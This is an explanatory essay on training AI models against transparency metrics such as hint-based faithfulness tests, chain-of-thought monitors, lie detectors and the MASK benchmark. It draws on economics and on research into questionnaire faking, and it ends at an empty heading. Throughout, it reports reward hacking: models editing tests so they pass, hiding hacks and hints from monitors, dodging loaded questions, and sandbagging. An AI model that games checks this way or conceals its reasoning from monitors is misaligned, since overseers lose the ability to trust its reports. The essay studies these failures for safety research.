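# Training AI models on transparency metrics and the risk of learned impression management

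## What a transparency metric measures and what it means to train on one

A transparency metric is any score meant to measure how honest, faithful or open an AI model is about what it did and why. Developers use these scores to judge how far they can rely on a model's account of itself. They can also use them to train the model, by rewarding it for high scores. This training may make the model more honest, or it may produce learned impression management, in which the score rises without a corresponding increase in transparency.

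Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software. The model writes out its reasoning before it acts (its chain of thought), and sometimes this reasoning describes a plan to edit the tests so that they pass without fixing the bug. This is called reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. The developer adds a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning, and lowers the reward whenever the monitor finds talk of cheating. By the end of training, the monitor finds almost none. The model may have stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it, and the developer can't tell which from the score, because it rises either way. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar result at Google, where hacking terms became 61% rarer over a small training run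 while unmentioned hacks became more common.

### Rewards and what goes into them

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and writes by repeatedly drawing from those probabilities. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a grader gives it a numerical score called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded answers more probable. When nobody can write down a grading rule, developers use preference learning, in which people or another model pick the better of two answers and the model being trained learns from those choices.

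On-policy training grades text that the current version of the model has just written. Off-policy training uses text from elsewhere, such as an earlier version or a human author. Developers often add a KL penalty (after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), which grows as the model drifts from a frozen reference copy, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training. Training then maximises the average of

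r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how much drift costs.

The reward r can include anything computable. Outcome-based training rewards only the result, such as whether the final answer is right. Training on a transparency metric means adding the metric to the reward or using it as the entire reward.

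Psychologists who build questionnaires distinguish a construct, the property they care about, from a measure, the procedure that yields a number. Anxiety and honesty are both constructs. Counting the boxes a patient ticks on an anxiety form is a measure of anxiety. A higher score is good evidence that the construct has increased only if little else could have raised the score, so it helps to know exactly how a transparency metric produces its number.

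### Hint tests of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how closely a model's stated reasons match what produced its answer. It differs from correctness. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a model can reach a right answer and give a fictitious derivation for it, or accurately report flawed reasoning. Researchers can't directly look up what produced an answer, so they plant a cause and check whether the model reports it.

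In early 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the version that most later work copies. *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the method. The researchers took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They recorded the model's answer to each question without a hint, then gave a separate copy of the model the same question with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a particular option. The six types of hint included a user's opinion, metadata with an answer field, leaked grading code and a notice that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

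In an example that Computing's *AI models are hiding their reasoning on purpose* reproduces, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to the plain question and C once a metadata hint pointed to C. A switch like that is the raw material of the test. When the model moved to the hinted option, a judge model read the chain of thought and decided whether it referred to the hint. The score is

(switches to the hinted option whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) ÷ (all switches to the hinted option),

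with a correction for switches that would have happened by chance. *CRoS* (2026), a recent paper that uses the same kind of score, reduces the chance problem at the source. Its questions are open-ended, which makes a lucky match with the hint unlikely, and it counts only cases where the model abandons a correct answer for the hinted wrong one.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process* reports rates of 20% and 29% for more troubling hints, such as unauthorised access. Chen and colleagues then tried outcome-based training on harder tasks, on the theory that a model that relies more on its reasoning will write more of it down. Faithfulness at first rose in relative terms by 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, as Computing reports, but then levelled off at 28%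 and 20%. When models learned in training to exploit a flaw in the scoring, they disclosed the exploit in fewer than 2% of cases.

These early 2025 results come from models that developers have since replaced, though the last finding has held up in at least one newer setting. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) trained a model on arithmetic problems with hints that were right 75% of the time. During ordinary reinforcement learning, the model came to follow wrong hints more and more often, but it still rarely mentioned hints.

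The percentages are less reliable. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download) and got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, where Chen and colleagues got 39%. Young's hints were more explicit, which may account for part of the gap. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also failed to reproduce the DeepSeek figures in 2026 and identified the judge model as a likely cause. On the same transcripts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher faithfulness rate than the older Claude 3 Opus, whose result was close to the published figure.

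In Young's data, the measured rate of acknowledgment depended on the procedure used, even though the models were the same. Across 10,276 switched answers, one judge model found an acknowledgment in 69.7%. A different procedure, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of judges, found one in 82.6%. For hints that appealed to a professor's opinion, the two figures were 53.9% and 97.3%, a gap of 43 points, probably because the keyword search accepted any mention of the professor while the judge model counted only signs that the answer depended on the hint.

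Another objection is that the test measures the wrong thing. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any explanation in words has to compress what happened inside the model, so a missing hint may show that the explanation is incomplete rather than false. An experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, supports this. METR noted that the original hints were so simple that a model could use them without writing anything down. It built harder hints, some of which models could use only by reasoning in writing. In 21,272 runs with hints of that kind, METR found three in which a model plausibly hid both the hint and the steps it took to work it out.

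I find this a fair defence of chains of thought, but it makes the hint test seem a worse training target. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* warns of optimising models for "saying hints". This could happen because the formula counts only switched answers, so a model isn't penalised for citing hints it ignored. If the judge checks only for a mention, a model that always mentioned any professor or metadata in the prompt would score perfectly, whatever had driven its answers.

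### Monitor-based scores

METR also tested whether a reader of the chain of thought can tell that the model used a clue, even when the model never admits it. Its automated detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of the others. This test measures monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict a property of a model's behaviour, such as misconduct, from what the observer can see.

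A model's reasoning can be monitorable without being completely faithful, or the reverse. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that skips the step 2 × 2 = 4 during a long multiplication. The reasoning is incomplete, but any competent reader can fill in the missing step. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier paper from the same OpenAI team, gives the opposite example of faithful reasoning in French, which is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

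To put a number on monitorability, Guan and colleagues need cases where they know the truth independently of the reasoning. Impossible coding tasks supply some, since a model that passes all the tests must have tampered with something. The monitor then gives its verdict on each run, and the score is

g-mean² = TPR × TNR.

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of innocent runs that it does not flag, or one minus the false positive rate. The score is TPR × TNR, which is the square of their geometric mean, hence the name. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0. The team rejected more familiar statistics such as accuracy because they change with how common the misbehaviour is. A model that cheats less after training would change the monitor's accuracy even if its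 reasoning were just as readable as before.

Hint tests need an adjusted formula, because a model may pick the hinted option for its own reasons. Suppose it does so 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint must then account for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71% of the hinted choices. The adjusted rate, TPR_mc, gives a monitor full marks for flagging at least 71% of them and proportionally less for flagging fewer. The score becomes

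g-mean² = TPR_mc × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀),

where TNR₁ covers runs in which the model saw the hint and did not choose the hinted option, and TNR₀ covers runs without the hint.

The developer in the software example used a much cruder metric, the share of runs that the monitor did not flag. This metric is easy to reward because it requires no ground truth, and it rises whether the model stops cheating or only stops mentioning it. If the model only stopped mentioning it, g-mean² would fall, because the monitor would miss those hacks. But g-mean² can be calculated only when someone can prove which runs were hacks.

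### Lie-detector scores

In this field, a lie detector is a classifier that estimates whether a response is deceptive, often from the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing text. Researchers train the classifier on activations from responses they know to be honest or deceptive. In the simplest design, it takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts the sum into a probability that the response is deceptive. The detector flags the response if that probability is above a chosen cutoff. Lowering the cutoff catches more lies but also flags more honest responses. The model's transparency score is the share of its responses that the detector doesn't flag, or their average probability of being honest.

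Such a detector does not rely on the model to describe its own conduct, but it does rely heavily on the examples it was trained on. If the deceptive examples also differed from the honest ones in topic or tone, the classifier may have learned to detect that difference instead of deception.

### Statements under pressure

Another kind of test compares what a model asserts when it has a reason to lie with what it asserts when it has none. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is the best-known test of this kind. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from the speaker's belief, with the intent that the listener accept the statement as true. A model's belief here is the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it towards a falsehood.

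Each of the 1,500 examples tests a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt gives the model a task, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal, in which a false answer would help. The researchers also ask about the proposition neutrally three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is binary. A judge model extracts a value for the proposition from every response, and a program compares the values. The example counts as a lie if the value stated under pressure (S) conflicts with the belief shown in the other responses (B). The honesty score is 1 − P(Lie), where P(Lie) is the share of examples counted as lies. A separate accuracy score compares B with the truth.

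Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power scored higher on accuracy (a rank correlation of 0.87) and, if anything, lower on honesty (−0.60). In early 2025, P(Lie) ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2. To check the benchmark's labels, Ren and colleagues removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies agreed with the labels 83.6% of the time.

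Evasive answers do not count as lies under this score, and neither do false statements from a model with no consistent belief. A model could therefore get a perfect 1 by dodging every loaded question, which should concern anyone training on the score. The benchmark also covers only false statements, not deception by omission, which is what hint tests look for.

### Impression management without intention

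The term impression management comes from research on how people answer questionnaires about themselves. In the 1980s the psychologist Delroy Paulhus divided socially desirable responding, which means answering so as to look good, into two parts. Impression management is deliberate, as when a job applicant ticks "never late" despite knowing they are often late. In self-deceptive enhancement, the applicant sincerely believes the false answer. By then, questionnaire designers had spent decades building validity scales, sets of items meant to show whether a person's other answers can be trusted, and Paulhus's division raised the question of which kind of responding those scales measured.

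The same question applies to MASK. A model that contradicts under pressure what it says when asked neutrally resembles the applicant who knows better. If a model repeats the same error in both settings, the error lowers its accuracy score but not its honesty score.

Learned impression management takes its name from Paulhus's term, but here it describes a result of training and need not be deliberate. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded outputs more probable, whatever process inside the model produced them, so a model can develop a habit of mentioning professors without having anything that amounts to a wish to impress. A developer can establish that a score no longer measures what it was supposed to without settling whether some models do have such a wish.

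### Training on a score and watching it

Chen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers, not for mentioning hints, and tracked how often the models mentioned them. The mention rate rose modestly as a side effect of training, so the rise was evidence about the model. It would have been much weaker evidence if they had rewarded mentions, because training would then have favoured anything that produced a mention.

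Guan and colleagues write that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought while it keeps measuring their monitorability. A transparency score can rise or fall during training even if nobody trains on it. Guan and colleagues saw average monitorability rise early in two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs and then mostly hold, with a considerable dip midway through one. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, found that reinforcement learning for accuracy often lowered faithfulness.

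A transparency score can mislead even when it is only tracked and not used in training. One of OpenAI's tests, which covered sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), seemed to show monitorability falling late in a training run. Guan and colleagues reanalyzed the results and traced the drop to noise. The model was hardly sandbagging any more, so the monitor had almost no real cases to detect.

Other researchers have rewarded faithfulness directly, but this does not always work. *Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model according to how much its decisions depended on its written reasoning, measured by disturbing the reasoning and checking whether the decision changed. Neither faithfulness nor the quantity the reward targeted measurably improved. The paper's explanation is that a model can earn this reward by depending on the presence of a block of reasoning, regardless of its content.

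Monitoring a metric is also hard to separate from training on it. A team that trains twenty versions of a model and releases the one with the best MASK score has selected for MASK, even though the score was never part of a reward. Training can also affect a metric indirectly. Guan and colleagues note that rewarding a model's final answers sometimes changes how it writes its reasoning. It is therefore useful to have a held-out measure, one that played no part in training or in choosing the model. Ren and colleagues keep 500 of their examples private to catch models that have overfitted to the public ones. This guards against memorised questions, but it would not expose a model that had learned to evade, because evasion scores just as well on the private set.

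## When rewarding a score produces honesty and when it produces appearance

Suppose a model's transparency score is S = h + f, where h is honesty and f is presentation, meaning anything else that raises the score, such as mentioning every professor in the prompt or dodging loaded questions. A given increase in either part raises the reward by the same amount. The effect of training therefore depends on how easily each part changes and on whether increasing one limits the other. Economists studied a similar problem when they asked how to pay people for work that an employer can only partly measure.

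### Separate costs

Let w be the weight of the score in the reward. Suppose that reaching honesty h costs h² and reaching presentation f costs f²/4, so presentation is cheaper but both become more expensive the further they go. Training then maximises

w(h + f) − h² − f²/4.

At the maximum, a small increase in either honesty or presentation adds as much cost as reward. This gives w = 2h for honesty, so h = w/2, and w = f/2 for presentation, so f = 2w.

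With w = 1, honesty is 0.5, presentation is 2 and the score is 2.5. Doubling w to 2 raises honesty to 1, presentation to 4 and the score to 5. The model has become more honest, but honesty accounts for only 0.5 of the 2.5-point gain. A developer who attributed the whole gain to honesty would overestimate the improvement in honesty fivefold.

If honesty and presentation vary independently across answers and are normally distributed, shifting the average of either by d incurs a KL penalty of d²/(2σ²) for drifting from the untrained model, where σ² is its variance and the penalty has weight 1. The penalties above fit a model whose answers have a variance of 0.5 in honesty and 2 in presentation. The same shift incurs a smaller penalty in presentation because the untrained model's answers already vary more in it, which gives training more to select from.

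In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use as a benchmark the case where effort on one task doesn't affect the cost of effort on another. An employer can then set the incentive for each task separately. They focus mainly on tasks that do interact.

Adding a term c·h·f to the cost in the example shows how much this matters. With w = 1 and c = 0.25, each part makes the other harder to produce, and honesty falls from 0.5 to about 0.27. At c = 0.5 it falls to zero. If c is −0.25, each part makes the other easier to produce, and honesty rises to 0.8. A positive c is plausible when answers have a length limit and stock phrases about openness crowd out actual disclosures. A negative c is plausible when keeping an accurate record of its work helps a model both report honestly and write a polished report.

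### A shared budget

Suppose a model has one unit of effort to divide between honesty and presentation, and the score is S = 2h + 3f, where h and f now stand for the effort put into each. Putting all the effort into honesty gives a score of 2, and putting it all into presentation gives 3. Any mixture falls in between, so all the effort goes to presentation. Giving the score more weight in the reward doesn't change this, because presentation still adds more per unit of effort.

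If the developer improves the test so that honesty adds 4 points per unit of effort instead of 2, the model switches all its effort to honesty. It does so once honesty adds more than the 3 points that presentation adds. Raising honesty's points from 2 to 2.9 has no effect on behaviour, while raising them from 2.9 to 3.1 changes it completely. A developer who stopped at 2.9 might wrongly conclude that better tests don't help. The score would be little use as a guide, since it rises only from 3 to 3.1 when the model moves all its effort from presentation to honesty. A slightly better trick can also undo the gain by making presentation add more points than honesty again.

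Diminishing returns to each activity make the change more gradual. If the score is 2√h + 3√f, honesty gets 31% of the effort, and doubling its payoff from 2 to 4 raises its share to 64%.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run on legal reasoning that closely resembles the all-presentation outcome. The reward scored surface features of the model's answers, and all of these features shifted substantially in the intended direction. Over about 15,000 reward calculations, this surface reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the surface reward averaged 1.02 and the true reward averaged 0.03.

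Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove an extreme version of this worry for a building contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether the contractor is careful, and a job done without any care is worthless. If care and speed compete for the same attention, any bonus for speed leads the contractor to put all of it into speed. The best contract then pays a fixed wage with no bonus, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

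Holmstrom and Milgrom's proof assumes that people will do some work without an incentive and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. A model that already discloses a good deal is in a similar position. If disclosure and presentation compete, rewarding a score that mostly responds to presentation could leave the model less honest than it would be without that reward. The same comparison of payoffs determines when a model does better by confessing to a fault, and how accurate a lie detector must be to make evasion a worse choice than honesty.

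### Several tests at once

Rewarding scores can produce honest work even when cheating is the more efficient way to raise each score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, illustrate this with a student who is graded on a test and a piece of homework. A unit of effort spent cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test, and a unit spent copying homework adds 3 points to the homework. A unit spent studying adds 2 points to each. If the teacher weights the two equally, a unit of studying earns 4 points in total and a unit of cheating earns 3. When points rise in proportion to effort, studying remains the better strategy as long as the test and the homework each count for less than two thirds of the grade.

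Their general condition compares one unit of the effort the teacher wants with the least unwanted effort that would do as much for every score. Matching a unit of study takes 2/3 of a unit of cheating on the test and 2/3 of a unit of copying, or 4/3 in all. Because that is more than 1, some set of weights will make studying the best choice. In the shared-budget example with one score, 2/3 of a unit of presentation matches a whole unit of honesty, so no weight can make honesty the best choice.

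Kleinberg and Raghavan also prove that if the desired effort can be produced by a scoring rule that never penalises a higher feature value, it can also be produced by a weighted sum of the features. So if no weighted sum of a developer's existing transparency metrics makes honesty the best strategy, the developer needs a different metric, because a more elaborate formula of this kind won't work either.

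This favours combining metrics that can't be gamed with the same trick. A hint test might work well with a lie detector that reads the model's activations, because learning to mention hints has no obvious effect on those activations. Two judge models that both reward a candid tone would work poorly together. If adopting that tone adds 3 points to each score, the model gains 6 points, more than the 4 it would gain from honesty.

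Developers can also add only so many metrics. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI training and point out that a model with more tools has many more things to get right. Ten tools form 45 pairs, so if every pair interacts, a developer might have 55 aspects of quality to check, one for each tool and each pair. They argue that evaluation budgets won't grow as fast as the number of aspects, though their proof assumes that each aspect needs its own share of the budget.

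### Uneven faking and rankings

Developers also use transparency scores to compare models or to choose among versions of one model. The ranking doesn't change if presentation adds 10 points to every score, but it can be wrong if some models are better at presentation than others.

Suppose that h and f vary independently across models and that h has variance 1. The covariance of S and h is then 1, and the variance of S is 1 + Var f, which gives

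correlation of score with honesty = 1/√(1 + Var f).

The correlation between honesty and score is 1 if all models present themselves equally well (Var f = 0), 0.71 if Var f = 1, and 0.5 if Var f = 3. At 0.5, differences in honesty account for only a quarter of the variation in scores.

Raising the stakes makes this worse. In the model in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019), an observer sees a person's natural action plus an amount of gaming, which is proportional to the person's gaming ability and to how strongly the observer's decision depends on what the observer sees. Doubling that dependence doubles everyone's gaming, so it also doubles the gaps between good and bad gamers and quadruples Var f. If Var f started at 1, it becomes 4, and the correlation drops from 0.71 to 0.45. The companion paper *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) also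 finds, in a more general setting, that higher stakes make observations more informative about gaming ability and less informative about natural actions.

They advise responding to the score less than the data seem to justify. In one illustration, a decision-maker who ignores gaming changes the decision by 1 for each extra point. Re-estimating the relationship after people adapt eventually brings this down to 0.7. Committing to 0.6 would do better still, because people game a weaker rule less and their scores become more informative. For a developer, this would mean giving a transparency metric less weight in training than its accuracy before training suggests.

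The formula is sensitive to the assumption that honesty and presentation are independent. With Var f = 1, a covariance of 0.5 between them raises the correlation from 0.71 to 0.87, while a covariance of −0.5 lowers it to 0.5. Frankel and Kartik note that manipulation need not destroy any information if those with more of the desired quality also find it easier to get high scores. Manipulation then inflates everyone's score but keeps them in the correct order.

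### Goodhart's and Campbell's laws

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, adds that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more they corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's examples included school tests, which can be informative under normal teaching but lose their value and damage education when scores become the goal. The small training run in Google's Gemini 4 Argon report fits Campbell's law well. The model's reasoning mentioned hacking less often while unmentioned hacks became more common, so the reasoning became a poorer guide for any monitor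 reading it.

Neither law implies that training on a measure always fails. A measure can become less informative while the thing it measures improves, as the separate-cost example shows. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds this distinction into its definition of reward hacking, which requires that the measure correlate with the true goal in the behaviour of a starting model, and that optimising the measure leave the true goal less well met than it was at the start. The separate-cost example is not reward hacking by this definition, since honesty rises. It still involves learned impression management, because the score rises five times as much as honesty does.

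Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, work out when each result occurs. They write the measure as the goal plus a gap and consider only cases where the measure exceeds a rising threshold. If the goal and the gap both follow bell curves, and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising with the threshold. Suppose honesty has variance 1 and an independent gap has variance 0.5. At high thresholds, each extra point of score comes with about two thirds of a point of honesty. Yet among the cases above the threshold, the correlation between score and honesty shrinks towards zero, because those cases have nearly the same score. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the benign Goodhart's law.

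The result is different if the gap between score and goal has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than a bell curve allows. A judge model that gives an enormous score to one odd phrase would produce such a gap, and the highest-scoring answers would mostly be those containing the phrase. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) had already shown that the tail determines whether excessive optimisation is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the largest gaps tend to occur where the goal is low, so selecting ever higher scores pushes the goal towards its minimum.

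Maier, Maier and David (2025) are much more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that strong optimisation plausibly causes harm by default and that nobody can predict the point at which it becomes harmful, so developers need a principled limit on how far they optimise general-purpose systems. The second claim seems more convincing than the first, because so much depends on the shape of the gap between the score and what it is meant to measure. But developers may still be able to see that point during training if they track a held-out measure.

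### What the effort models leave out

Both effort models solve for the best possible allocation of effort, and Kleinberg and Raghavan explicitly assume that people behave rationally and optimally. Training doesn't guarantee optimal behaviour. Maier and colleagues list three reasons why a trained model falls short of its objective: it can't represent every possible behaviour, it learns from limited data, and the algorithm stops before finding the optimum. A developer may benefit when the algorithm stops early.

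In an example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), a model can give three answers to a prompt, and the reward depends 60% on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature.

| Answer | Starting probability | Acceptability | Irrelevant feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

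At the start of training, the reward correlates strongly with acceptability (0.88), but it is highest for C, the worst answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, ideal training gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times e^(reward/β). With β = 0.05, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to 0.86, mainly because A displaces B. With β = 0.005, the model mostly answers C, and average acceptability falls to 0.55. With no penalty, it would fall to 0.4.

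*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the same pattern in experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who optimised language models against an imperfect learned reward. Performance under a stronger reward model eventually fell, both when they used reinforcement learning and when they generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls Goldilocks' law, that an imperfect reward can still improve on the status quo if the system pursuing it is sufficiently constrained. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty for straying from the starting model can guarantee a minimum level of true improvement, and that a smaller penalty is enough when the measure is more accurate.

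Exploration also matters, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model writes. Answer C has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts. A trick with a starting probability of one in ten million would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million attempts, however high its reward. Likewise, if a model almost never volunteers that it took a shortcut, training has few chances to reward that honesty. The model also learns about the grading rule only through the rewards it receives. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) comes closer to this situation by extending Kleinberg and Raghavan's approach to people who only partly understand how a classifier judges them.

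A model's starting dispositions affect how much damage an incomplete metric does. Wang and Huang represent them with a number λ between 0 and 1, which is how much the evaluation, rather than goals the model has already absorbed, drives its behaviour. Suppose two qualities are equally important, effort on each has square-root returns, and the developer measures only one. The ideal split of effort is 50–50, but the unmeasured quality gets 20% if λ is 0.5 and 45% if λ is 0.1. Wang and Huang call such distortion inevitable, and within their model it is. But they measure it against an ideal allocation, so their proof doesn't show that training leaves a model worse than it was before. They also acknowledge that an unmeasured quality suffers less when effort on a measured one also improves it.

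Finally, the effort models treat the difficulty of each behavior as fixed, but training changes which behaviors come easily to the model. If the probability of answer C rises from 2% to 20% early in a run, the algorithm has ten times as many chances to reinforce it. Two runs with the same reward could therefore produce models that behave differently if answer C happened to appear sooner in one of them.

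## How people fake questionnaires and how much it changes their scores

A personality questionnaire has the same weakness as the score S = h + f. A job applicant's conscientiousness score depends on how conscientious the applicant is (h) and how much they inflate their answers to get the job (f). Psychologists call this inflation "faking" and have been trying to detect it for more than a century. Their studies show how large f is in people and how much it varies between them.

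### Answering one item

Suppose a school leaver applying for an apprenticeship at a bank has to rate the item "I am well-organized" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In the standard account, people answer such an item in four stages. They work out what it means, recall relevant facts about themselves, judge how well those facts fit the item, and choose a point on the scale.

An honest applicant might remember two missed deadlines and a lost bus pass, decide that the statement fits rather badly, and answer 3. A faking applicant can depart from this process at any stage. When reading the item, they guess that the bank wants reliability. They may then remember only the one school trip they planned well. When judging the item, they think about which answer the bank wants. If 3 still comes to mind, they can change it to 6, and may avoid 7 because it could look suspicious.

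Roger Tourangeau and Kenneth Rasinski proposed a version of this account in 1988 and placed distortion entirely in the final editing step. In 2011, Matthias Ziegler found that faking affects all four stages. Narcissism was related to faking in the last stage and self-deception to faking in earlier ones, which fits Paulhus's division between deliberate and sincere self-flattery. For example, an applicant who remembers only the school trip may sincerely believe their answer of 6.

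Other applicants picture an ideal bank employee and answer as that person would, without considering their own habits. In *Applicant Faking on Personality Tests*, Tett and Simonet (2021) call this "reactive responding." They call answers that contradict what applicants believe about themselves "fraudulent faking."

In *Faking in Self‐Report Personality Scales*, Röhner, Schütz and Ziegler (2025) analysed 533 descriptions of how people had just faked a questionnaire about extraversion or about how much they enjoy thinking. Some aimed for high scores and others for low ones. The descriptions contained 22 general behaviours and 13 more specific ones, including playing a role and taking steps to avoid detection, and people combined them in many ways. The list probably isn't complete, since people can't report what they did without noticing. The researchers had also told participants which trait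 the questionnaire measured, whereas real applicants usually have to guess.

### Motivation, ability and opportunity

Theories of faking differ in their details, but Röhner and colleagues note that they all include motivation, ability and opportunity.

People's motivation to fake depends on what they stand to gain. In *The Impact of Response Distortion on Preemployment Personality Testing and Hiring Decisions*, Rosse, Stecher and colleagues (1998) gave the same questionnaire to 197 applicants and 73 current employees at a property management firm in a Colorado ski resort. The applicants wanted jobs as housekeepers, laundry attendants, maintenance workers and front desk clerks. The employees had little reason to fake, because the researchers promised that management would not see individual answers.

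The ability to fake includes knowing which answer the employer wants. More agreement is better for "I am well-organized", but a moderate answer to "I am talkative" can look better than the strongest one, so an applicant who always picks the strongest answer will sometimes overshoot. Ability also depends on how obvious the item is. Vidotto, Anselmi and colleagues tested this in *Using Overt and Covert Items in Self-Report Personality Tests* (2018), using a 27-item scale for alexithymia, which is difficulty recognising and expressing emotions. Psychotherapists classed 21 items as overt, such as "I clearly recognize the emotions I feel", and six as covert, such as "My physical sensations confuse me". The researchers asked 267 students to imagine applying for a job they badly wanted. Students whose job description called for emotional detachment produced more alexithymic scores than students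 whose description called for spontaneity. The difference appeared on both kinds of item but was larger on the overt ones. Vidotto and colleagues chose alexithymia because few people know much about it. Covert items about being organised would probably be harder to write.

Opportunity is how much room the test and the situation leave for faking. An applicant whose honest answer is already the highest option can't raise it. An employer can check a diploma but can't easily check whether someone plans ahead. Rosse and colleagues cite evidence that applicants are dishonest more often on application forms when nobody can verify the answer.

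### How much scores rise

Researchers usually report the size of faking as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical standard deviation within the groups. In the ski resort study, applicants averaged 58.3 on self-discipline and workers averaged 51.7. The standard deviations were 7.8 and 9.3, which average about 8.6, so d = 6.6/8.6 = 0.77. If both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the average applicant scores higher than 78% of the workers.

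The simplest way to measure faking is to ask one group to answer honestly and another to make the best possible impression. A 1995 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) by Ones, Viswesvaran and Korbin found that telling people to make a good impression can raise their scores by nearly half a standard deviation. Viswesvaran and Ones published another meta-analysis of instructed faking in 1999.

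In *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006) pooled 33 studies that compared real applicants with non-applicants. They found smaller differences than Viswesvaran and Ones had. The table compares their results with those from the ski resort, which are averaged over the parts of each trait that Rosse and colleagues measured.

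| Trait | d in Birkeland and colleagues | d in Rosse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Emotional stability | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The pooled figures are a better guide to what is typical than the ski resort figures, which come from a single employer and cover only one part of openness. But the pooled figures average over very different jobs. When Birkeland and colleagues ranked traits by how much applicants' scores differed from other people's, the order was substantially different for sales jobs and some others, which suggests that applicants concentrate on whatever the job seems to require. The pooled figures will therefore understate how much applicants fake the traits that matter for a particular job.

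The two designs also measure different things. Instructed experiments mostly measure how well people can fake, because the researcher gives them a reason to fake and removes the risk. Real applicants decide for themselves whether to fake, so their average score also depends on how many do. If 40% of them raised their scores by one standard deviation and the rest answered honestly, the average would rise by only 0.4 standard deviations.

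Comparing applicants with current workers could be misleading if the two groups really differ in personality. Rosse and colleagues think such a difference is unlikely at the ski resort, because the firm had hired similar people from the same labour market for years. They expected the workers to be at least as conscientious as the applicants, so the comparison would, if anything, understate faking.

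Testing the same people twice avoids this problem. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) pooled 20 studies in which people took a test once as real applicants and once when little was at stake. Scores were moderately higher when people were applying. The increase was larger in studies that tested people as applicants first, so even this design doesn't give a single figure for the effect of applying. The difference may arise because people who have already answered honestly want to stay consistent.

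### Changes in rank

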